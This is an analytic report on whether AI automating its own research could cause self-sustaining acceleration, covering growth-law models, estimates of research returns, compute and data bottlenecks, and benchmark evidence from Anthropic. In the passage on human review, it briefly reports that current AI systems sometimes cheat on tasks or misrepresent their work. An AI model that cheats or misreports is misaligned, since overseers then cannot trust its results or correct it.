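
The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research effort is applied in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate of efficiency. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort makes efficiency grow only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work and some steps have to wait for others.

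The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Once they have removed the obvious waste from a training method, the next doubling takes more ideas and more failed experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed much more research labour over time to keep improving at the same rate.

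The ratio of the two exponents gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, researchers need four times the effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate after it doubles. Each doubling of effort yields half a doubling of efficiency, so r is 0.5. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so analysts can estimate it from historical trends without knowing λ and β separately.

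### A burst that fades

Suppose AI tools raise research effort tenfold overnight, and effort then goes back to growing at its old pace. Take λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a software trend of 3x a year. Software growth jumps at once to √10, or about 3.2, times its trend. Efficiency then rises above its old path, which makes each further gain harder. After t years, efficiency is x times what it would have been without the burst:

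x = √10 − (√10 − 1) × 3^(−t)

The speed-up fades as software gets further ahead of its trend. If software is at x times its trend level, it grows √10/x times as fast as trend. After six months, x is 1.9 and software grows about 1.65 times as fast as trend. After a year, x is 2.4 and software grows 1.3 times as fast. In the long run, x approaches 3.2 and growth returns to trend, but software stays about one year of progress ahead.

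If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, effective compute at first grows about 1.9 times as fast as the baseline of 15x a year. Over the whole first year it grows about 37x instead of 15x, which is 1.3 times the baseline rate. This would be a short-run acceleration without a runaway loop, because AI raises research effort only once and the calculation doesn't depend on the improved algorithms producing better AI researchers.

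Higher returns make the burst last longer. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, r rises to 1, and software growth is still 1.65 times trend after a year. The lasting gain is tenfold, or about two years of software progress.

The calculation assumes that effort resumes its previous growth after the jump. With r at 0.5, a software trend of 3x a year requires effort to grow 9x a year, much faster than labs have been adding staff or chips. If effort stayed flat after the tenfold jump, software growth would fall below its old trend in about seven and a half months.

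### A loop that keeps accelerating

Once AI does the research, better algorithms can supply the extra effort themselves. A company can use them to run more AI researchers on the same chips, or to train more capable ones. If research effort grows in proportion to A, the law becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β (r < 1), each gain in efficiency slows the next one and growth fades. If they are equal (r = 1), growth holds steady. If λ is larger (r > 1), each gain speeds up the next and growth keeps accelerating.

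Only the last case, where progress keeps accelerating, is a self-sustaining acceleration. METR (2026) prefers this term to "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous growth.

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still prolong a burst of progress. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, suppose the same tenfold jump in effort comes from AI systems doing research, which then improve along with the algorithms. Software growth would stay above trend for about 15 months, twice as long as if effort stayed flat after the jump, without any more people or chips.

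Chan and colleagues work out a case in which progress keeps accelerating. The group of 22 includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They assume that AI has fully automated the research, ignore shortages of compute and data, and use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference, 0.39, determines how fast growth accelerates. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate is therefore ten times higher after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings of efficiency.

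How long that takes depends on the starting rate. At 3x a year, the initial growth rate is ln 3, and solving the law gives:

A^(−0.39) = 1 − 0.39 × ln 3 × t

Growth is ten times as fast when A^0.39 reaches 10, which makes the left side 0.1. Solving for t gives 0.9/(0.39 × ln 3), or about 2.1 years. By then, efficiency has risen about 370-fold, which would have taken 5.4 years at the old trend. Chan and colleagues get about 17 months because they start from a faster trend, in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months instead of every 7.6.

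The table compares this loop with the fading burst. Both start from a software trend of 3x a year, with training compute growing 5x a year throughout. All figures are growth rates relative to trend.

| Time | Fading burst: software | Fading burst: effective compute | Accelerating loop: software | Accelerating loop: effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.2 times | 1.9 times | 1 times | 1 times |
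| 6 months | 1.65 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.0 times | 7 times | 3.4 times |

In the first year, efficiency rises more in the fading burst (7.3x) than in the accelerating loop (4.2x). The size of an early speed-up is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last. Whether growth is still rising after six months or a year is a better guide, though noise in capability scores would make this hard to see quickly.

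The accelerating case leaves out any initial jump, even though full automation would probably raise effort at once. If growth started at eight times the trend, every step would take an eighth as long, and a further tenfold increase would take about three months. The formula is hard to believe at that speed, because a single large training run can take that long.

The formula also breaks down if it runs for too long. At the 3x trend, it predicts infinite efficiency after 2.3 years. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than models inspired by economics suggest, because the time for one trip around the feedback loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. An acceleration over two or three years depends on how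 long r stays above 1, and physical limits must eventually push it below 1.

### Estimating r from past research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If software doubles more often than the number of researchers, r is above 1.

They collected efficiency trends from several fields. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It halved every four to six months for translation and every four months for Go, although those estimates were rougher and covered shorter periods. For language models, they started from Epoch AI's estimate that training compute halves about every eight months. An informal estimate put the halving time for running costs at 3.6 months, but it includes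 cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running the models.

A six-month doubling time means 4x growth a year. If research staff grow 2x to 3x a year, as at frontier laboratories, r is between about 1.3 and 2. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and that feedback could therefore overcome diminishing returns after full automation.

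Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a fading loop. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who published papers. Their estimates will be inaccurate if researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate.

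Compute also grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger experiments or from methods that work only at large scale. That would make the estimates of r too high for a period in which chips are fixed. But most estimates leave out post-training, which could make them too low. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested the growth law on industries that improve by a few percent a year, and it may not hold at the speeds considered here.

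Even a good estimate of r would not be enough to predict how fast growth accelerates, because that also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. With a λ of 0.6 and the same r of about 1.4, λ−β falls from 0.39 to 0.17. Growth still accelerates, but a tenfold increase in the growth rate takes almost five years instead of 2.1. It also requires efficiency to improve about a millionfold, and software might reach its limits before then.

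Diminishing returns alone do not rule out a self-sustaining loop either. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. In the growth law, this means β is above zero, which Chan and colleagues also assume. The loop would fade only if β were larger than λ.

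### A simulation of full automation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* combines these factors in a simulation. The simulation begins when a company has an AI system that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This raises research labour 900-fold, while the company's compute stays fixed.

The simulation uses the growth law, with research effort split equally between labour and experiment compute in the median case. Software counts as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to software by definition. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p is λ multiplied by labour's weight in research effort. The value of r declines steadily as software improves and reaches zero at a ceiling.

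Thousands of combinations of four uncertain inputs are possible, so the simulation draws values at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

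The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mostly from surveys and rough calculations. Five AI researchers' answers implied a 10x speed-up in software progress when they were asked about the total, and 28x when they estimated the sources of the gain separately. A simple economic model gave 15x. The median estimate of 8x is deliberately lower, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

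The distance to the ceiling is mainly a guess. It starts from human learning, which uses perhaps a ten-thousandth of the compute that training such an AI might need. It then multiplies that gap by 10,000 to 10 billion to account for possible improvements on the brain, such as better data and fewer biological constraints.

The median for r begins with an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition and then goes through several adjustments:

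| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further improvements | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers cannot exploit new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Small changes to these adjustments could move r across the threshold. The first adjustment multiplies r by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and keeping the other adjustments in proportion would give a final r of about 1.

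The simulation gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about 20% for more than ten years. The probabilities that the same amounts happen within four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" includes the usual contributions of software and compute, which are assumed to be equal. Since compute is fixed in the simulation, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

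Much of the one-year result comes from the assumed initial speed-up. If software progress jumped by an amount drawn from the range in the table and then held steady, there would be a 60% chance of at least a 6x jump, enough for three years of progress in one, and a 17% chance of at least a 20x jump, enough for ten. The full simulation gives similar figures, 57% and 18% before rounding, because runs in which progress fades roughly cancel out those in which it accelerates.

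Feedback matters more for the shorter, four-month period. If the initial speed-up held steady, there would be only a 21% chance of three years of progress in that time, and no chance of ten years, because software would have to improve 60 times as fast as before. The simulation gives higher chances, 41% and 12% respectively, because growth keeps accelerating in some runs.

In the median case, feedback adds little. Each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the last, and r falls to 1 after software has covered one-sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Progress then starts to slow from a pace about eight times the old trend.

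Two variants give similar results. In one, training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up. This uses up some of the efficiency gains but barely changes the probabilities. The other introduces AI assistance gradually over five years. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, but this variant also assumes a higher r and more room for improvement, because it begins earlier.

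The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, with results reliable to one significant figure at most. It assumes smooth progress, with no new paradigm and no sudden end to the current one. It also assumes that more effective compute keeps improving capabilities as much as in the past, and that nobody pauses to check safety or understand what the AI has done. The model holds compute fixed, which makes the estimate conservative because more chips would probably become available.

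### The strength of the loop today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether the AI of 2026 already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It multiplies the strengths of three links in a feedback loop: better algorithms raise AI capabilities, better capabilities increase research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

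For the last link, the paper takes r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about 3x a year. For the first link, it estimates that the ECI rises 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The condition is then met if one more ECI point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The paper has no direct measurement of that middle link, so it makes a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. Anthropic staff later reported a 4x labour uplift from a newer model. Spread over 16 points, that uplift is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would take a roughly tenfold uplift over the same 16 points.

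The 9% is probably too high. The self-reported 4x is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper. Labour is also only part of research effort. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a 4x labour uplift doubles research effort, or only about 4% per ECI point. The threshold may also be too low. Under the rough conversion used earlier, the ECI rises 4 points per factor of e instead of 6.5, which would raise the threshold to 25%.

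But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest few. If labour uplift had been 2x until the last five points and then doubled to 4x, each of those five points would have raised it by about 15%. The paper finds ample evidence that the effect has been growing and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It also mentions a slower loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. That loop could help sustain an acceleration that algorithms alone could not.

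The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop is much further from the threshold, and would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion. Part of his case is that OpenAI's models could complete real research tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks took a person about 15 minutes or less.

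*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches a similar answer with less optimistic inputs. Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x. If a 2x labour uplift raises research effort only 1.4x over the same 16 points, each point adds about 2% to research effort. The loop would then have to be about seven times as strong.

Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* adds that experiments show steep diminishing returns when many agents work together on a hard problem. More agents can solve many separate problems faster, but they help much less with difficult ones. This corresponds to a low λ in the growth law. If AI researchers are worse than people at dividing up hard problems, estimates of r from human research will be too high. With Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01, any λ below 1.01 would turn their accelerating case into a fading one.

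### Why the estimates differ

To compare the estimates on one scale, we can define the strength of the loop as r multiplied by the number of doublings in research effort that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency produces. If the strength is above 1, growth accelerates without outside help.

| Source | Situation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | AI in 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Average since early 2025 | About 0.6 |
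| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | Full automation | 1.2 at first, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation | About 1.4 |

The largest difference is between today's AI and full automation. In models of full automation, doubling efficiency is assumed to double research effort. With today's AI, people still do much of the work, and their number doesn't grow when algorithms improve. Based on the figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubling efficiency now increases research effort by only about 50%. A weak feedback loop in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining one later. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold, although they think newer systems are probably getting close.

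The assumption that research effort doubles with efficiency is also debatable. It is reasonable if better algorithms halve the cost of running an AI researcher, but less clear if they make training cheaper, because the benefit then depends on how much more useful a better-trained model is. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, and call this potentially questionable. The simulation instead uses an estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of labour. Without that gain, its median r would be well below 1.

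They also count research effort differently. Eth and Davidson count only researchers, so they credit people with the gains from growing experiment compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts compute too, so the same progress takes more input and r is lower.

The higher estimates agree with each other, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tom Davidson co-wrote all three papers on full automation and they draw on overlapping data about past progress. The two sides are not entirely independent either, since Whitfill helped produce both the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use and the calculation that puts today's loop below the threshold.

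The strength of the loop can also change as progress accelerates. In the growth spurts that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts, AI improves only some parts of training. If those parts use half the compute at first, making them 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once they are four times as efficient, the same improvement adds only 0.2%. The loop's strength could therefore start above 1 and fall below it.

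Even a spurt that stalls could matter in the short run. If the accelerating loop above stopped after a tenfold gain in efficiency, software growth would already have reached about 2.5 times its trend rate within 17 months. With compute still growing 5x a year, effective compute would then be growing 1.6 times as fast as the baseline.

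## Would a shortage of compute, time or data stop it?

A shortage of experiment compute would probably limit how fast progress could get and how long a speed-up could last, but it would not stop one from starting. Steps that take a fixed amount of time, such as waiting for results or for a person to check them, could hold back even the initial speed-up. A shortage of data matters less for AI research than for fields where AI cannot quickly test its own work.

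### The compute objection

AI researchers usually cannot tell from theory whether a new training method is better, so they have to run experiments, which need chips. More researchers can choose and design those experiments better, but only up to a point. After that, a laboratory with a billion AI researchers would be limited by the same number of chips as one with a million. Because improvements also get harder to find, progress with a fixed number of chips would eventually slow down.

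*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The square-root formula used in earlier sections leaves out this limit. In that formula, 100 times as much labour always makes software progress 10 times as fast, however scarce the chips are. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson states the objection with a more general formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

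speed of software progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is research labour, both relative to today. ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square-root formula. If ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits what can be achieved with any amount of the other.

If K stays at 1 while L grows, a negative ρ makes the term L^ρ shrink towards zero, which limits the speed to a maximum of (½)^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, that maximum is (½)^(−5), or 32. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today.

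The table shows how much the cap depends on ρ. The last column gives the labour uplift needed to double effective compute growth on the 15x baseline. This doubling requires software progress about 3.5 times as fast.

| ρ | Speed with 10x labour | With 100x | With 1,000x | With unlimited labour | Uplift needed to double overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | no cap | 12x |
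| −0.1 | 3.0x | 7.7x | 18x | 1,024x | 14x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x | 18x |
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.7x | 46x |
| −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x | impossible |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used an estimate for US manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that bottlenecks would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

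Adding diminishing returns gives a similar answer. Suppose unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress by the 5.7x cap, and each doubling of efficiency then halves the growth rate. Starting from a trend of 3x a year, growth would return to its old rate after about nine months, by which time efficiency would have risen 5.7x. That would still be a noticeable burst, since software would normally improve only about 2.3x in that time.

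Even a ρ of −0.4 would therefore allow effective compute growth to double for a while. Software alone couldn't produce METR's acceleration at that value, because tripling the overall growth rate requires software progress almost six times as fast. Only a ρ below about −0.56 would rule out a doubling.

### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson thinks economic estimates of ρ are a poor guide to AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could raise it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

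Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms at first struggle to use extra workers with the same equipment, and later invent production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, not years. They could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early, or look for improvements that need few experiments, such as better software tools around an existing model. A shortage of compute would be a hard limit only if it blocked every such route.

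He also thinks the implied caps are too low, because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of less than ten. If he is right, ρ can't be below about −0.3. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers rather than on measurement, and a sceptic could accept the low cap.

One reply to Davidson gives a historical argument against a strongly negative ρ. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold, while the number of frontier researchers has grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If neither could replace the other, labour would have become the bottleneck and laboratories would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share has not shrunk.

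The same reply describes a hypothetical laboratory with today's chips but researchers who think at a tenth of the speed. It would surely make much slower progress, so it would be an odd coincidence if speeding up researchers stopped helping just above the human level. Davidson found the historical argument persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against a version that counts only experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Laboratories have far more computing power than in 2012, but they probably can't run many more experiments of that size.

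Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He argues that bottlenecks in this range would make little difference until AI labour was several orders of magnitude greater than human labour. But in the table, with 1,000 times as much labour, progress is already three times as fast at a ρ of 0 as at −0.2.

He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That increase equals more than ten years of software progress at 3x a year, so it could not happen if ρ were −0.3 or lower.

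### Evidence from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips.

The method is to measure how companies respond to prices. Computation has become much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. This gives an estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A σ above 1 means there is no cap, and a σ of 0 means extra labour is useless without extra compute.

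In the first version of the model, the research input is the amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute and a shortage of chips would not stop an acceleration.

The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training runs. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is about zero, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

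The answer reverses because the price of the input falls in the first version and rises in the second. A single operation keeps getting cheaper, but frontier training runs have grown so fast that an experiment of a fixed size relative to those runs costs more each year, and its price has risen faster than wages. Companies have shifted spending from staff to compute, which looks like switching to a cheaper substitute in the first version, but like paying more and more for something researchers can't do without in the second.

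More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem, because they make a laboratory's research compute and its frontier run more powerful by the same factor. The number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same unless it shifts compute towards research or learns to predict large runs from smaller ones. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale were informative enough, the laboratory could run 1,000 times as many with the same compute.

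Neither estimate is reliable. The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The other estimate for that year, with 90% spent on experiments, would make research compute nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly distorted.

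The assumption also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the second equation, which leaves little variation for prices to explain. That would push the estimate of σ towards zero, whatever its true value.

The first result is fragile too, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when the researchers calculated compute prices differently. The new estimate is slightly below 1, although its margin of error includes 1. Taken literally, and with equal weights on labour and compute, it implies that software progress could reach at most about 300 times its current speed, a limit that would hardly matter in the short run.

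*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour to keep down the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Even without a hard cap, fixed compute weakens the feedback loop. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider a case in which compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour has one-third. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26%. According to a summary of the post, this cuts the effective returns to research to about a third of their previous level, below 1, so an acceleration would fade.

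Some models of explosive growth do not address this problem. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves out experiment compute and covers only the question of when AI can replace human thinking.

### Getting more from small experiments

AI may already be better than people at getting results from limited compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding model carried it out. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, also took part, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

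The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had doubled about every three months among frontier models since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

If better design counts as extra experiment compute, it raises the cap in proportion. At a ρ of −0.4, a 2.3x gain would lift the cap from 5.7x to 13x, although the formula may already count some of this gain as labour.

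The tasks in TasteVal are easy to check and give quick feedback, so results on them are weak evidence about near-frontier experiments. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. That is about 70,000 times the computation allowed in one TasteVal attempt. Some methods, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale, and some of these can even make results worse in small runs.

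Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs, and that further research could improve these predictions. They consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise calls the argument suggestive but the evidence shaky.

### Training runs and waiting for results

A frontier training run takes roughly three months today. If a laboratory could finish only one new model in that time, effective compute would have to grow 3.9x per model instead of 2.0x to double the overall growth rate. Progress would arrive in larger steps, but the length of training runs would not prevent a doubling.

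Training runs would also get shorter as progress sped up. A laboratory that starts a run later has less time to train before a given release date, but it can use better methods and more chips. The trade-off has a simple solution:

best length of a training run = 1 / growth rate of effective compute

This gives about four and a half months on the 15x baseline, or five weeks if software progressed eight times as fast. A laboratory could also rely more on post-training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

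The time experiments take may be a tighter limit, because researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish serial compute, which lets researchers run more rounds of experiments, from parallel compute, which only lets them run more experiments in each round. Buying more chips therefore doesn't always shorten the wait.

Suppose each improvement builds on the last, and some steps take as long as they do now however capable AI becomes. Software progress could then become 3.5 times as fast only if those steps make up no more than about 29% of the time an improvement now takes to go from idea to adoption. For METR's acceleration, the limit would be about 17%. Nobody has published these shares, and laboratories could partly avoid the limit by working on independent improvements in parallel.

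### Human review

People may remain a bottleneck even if AI does almost all the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that scientific discovery depends on a chain of new insights, each building on the last, and that adding more AI agents cannot shorten the chain. If this chain accounts for 10% of the work, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at about 10x, which would still be enough for a sudden acceleration. This cap also assumes that insights keep arriving at the human pace, which might not hold if a single AI could think much faster than a person.

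Checking AI's work could be a larger obstacle than producing ideas. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so adopting their results unchecked is risky. Suppose an improvement takes four months from idea to adoption, including one month of human review. Even if AI did everything else instantly, software progress would be at most four times as fast, which would raise overall growth to 2.2 times the baseline. If review took two of the four months, the limits would be 2 times for software and 1.4 times overall.

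The delay from human review is partly a choice, unlike a shortage of chips. A laboratory under competitive pressure could review less or leave more of the checking to AI. Governments could add to the delay, for example by requiring outside evaluation before a company uses a new model internally. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider such a requirement.

### Data and training environments

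The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Better algorithms may relieve some of this shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data.

In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning also makes developers less dependent on existing text. AI research suits this approach fairly well, since an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result. In fields such as biology, an AI may have to wait for slower and more expensive real-world tests.

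Training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, also take expert work to build. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them for frontier laboratories, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a lack of human expertise severely limits the pace. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to build environments that teach models to resist attacks, and the number of good specialists is limited. He warns that rushing the work produces poor environments.

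To address the shortage of data, laboratories spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and some guesses put data generation at around 20% of their compute. Transformer quotes Davidson's prediction that "the market economy will find a way". He expects AI to learn much more efficiently from limited data, as people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than a self-driving car needs.

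Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, disagrees. Much of what AI researchers know, such as how to coordinate dozens of projects or run a huge computing cluster, comes from experience and has never been written down. More efficient learning wouldn't help if the data doesn't exist. He thinks that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC spent months recording and narrating their work, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail. He expects many such delays to stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

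Reed's argument is strongest for chip production and other physical work. AI that is poor at running a chip factory could still accelerate effective compute growth by rapidly improving training methods, and many copies of a model could pool what they learn from thousands of experiments.

### Which limits could bind within a year?

A shortage of compute is unlikely to prevent the first jump. If AI made researchers ten times as fast, overall growth would be 1.9 times the baseline if ρ is 0 and 1.6 times if ρ is −0.4. The two values give very different results only with much more AI labour. In that case, a strong bottleneck could end the burst within a year, although new chips would keep arriving and partly relieve it. METR has also said it saw no binding bottleneck at Anthropic.

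Waiting and human review could limit progress as soon as AI becomes good enough to do the rest of the work. Long training runs would delay the first results by a few months, then matter less as runs got shorter. A general shortage of text is unlikely to matter within a year. A shortage of expert-built training environments could matter that soon, but mainly by confining fast progress to programming, mathematics and AI research.

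## Has AI already begun to speed up its own development?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved about twice as fast as before on its own benchmark index, and outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks there attribute most of the current speed-up to AI. But the public cannot check much of their evidence, and Epoch AI's index of the whole frontier is still close to its earlier trend.

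### Claude Mythos Preview

The first sign of a speed-up came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A trend line through Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, eight in all, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which followed in spring 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, putting it about five months ahead of the trend. But it was close to the trend on Epoch AI's public index.

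The two indices may differ because Anthropic tunes its models more towards its internal benchmarks. Naam tried to put the Mythos Preview score on Epoch AI's scale, using a Claude Opus model for comparison, and got a less impressive jump.

Even if the jump was real, it may have come from one unusually large training run. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus models. On the rough conversion used earlier, and assuming the AECI has a similar scale, 5.8 points corresponds to 4.3 times as much effective compute. A laboratory could achieve that without any help from AI by increasing the share of its compute used for its largest run from 10% to a little over 40%.

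The next model's score supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, from the smaller tier, scored only 1.0 point above the old line, which is within the usual variation. If AI had already greatly improved Anthropic's training methods, the smaller model should have benefited too. However, Anthropic may have done much of the work on Opus 4.7 before its staff had used Mythos Preview for long.

Outside estimates of the speed-up from AI were also modest at the time. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing. Even if all of a researcher's work became 1.6 times as fast, the square-root formula would make overall progress 1.1 times as fast, which would be almost impossible to see in benchmark scores.

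Kwa later got a higher figure from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. Every formula he tried implied that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Doubling researchers' productivity would still make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

### Anthropic's measurements from August and September

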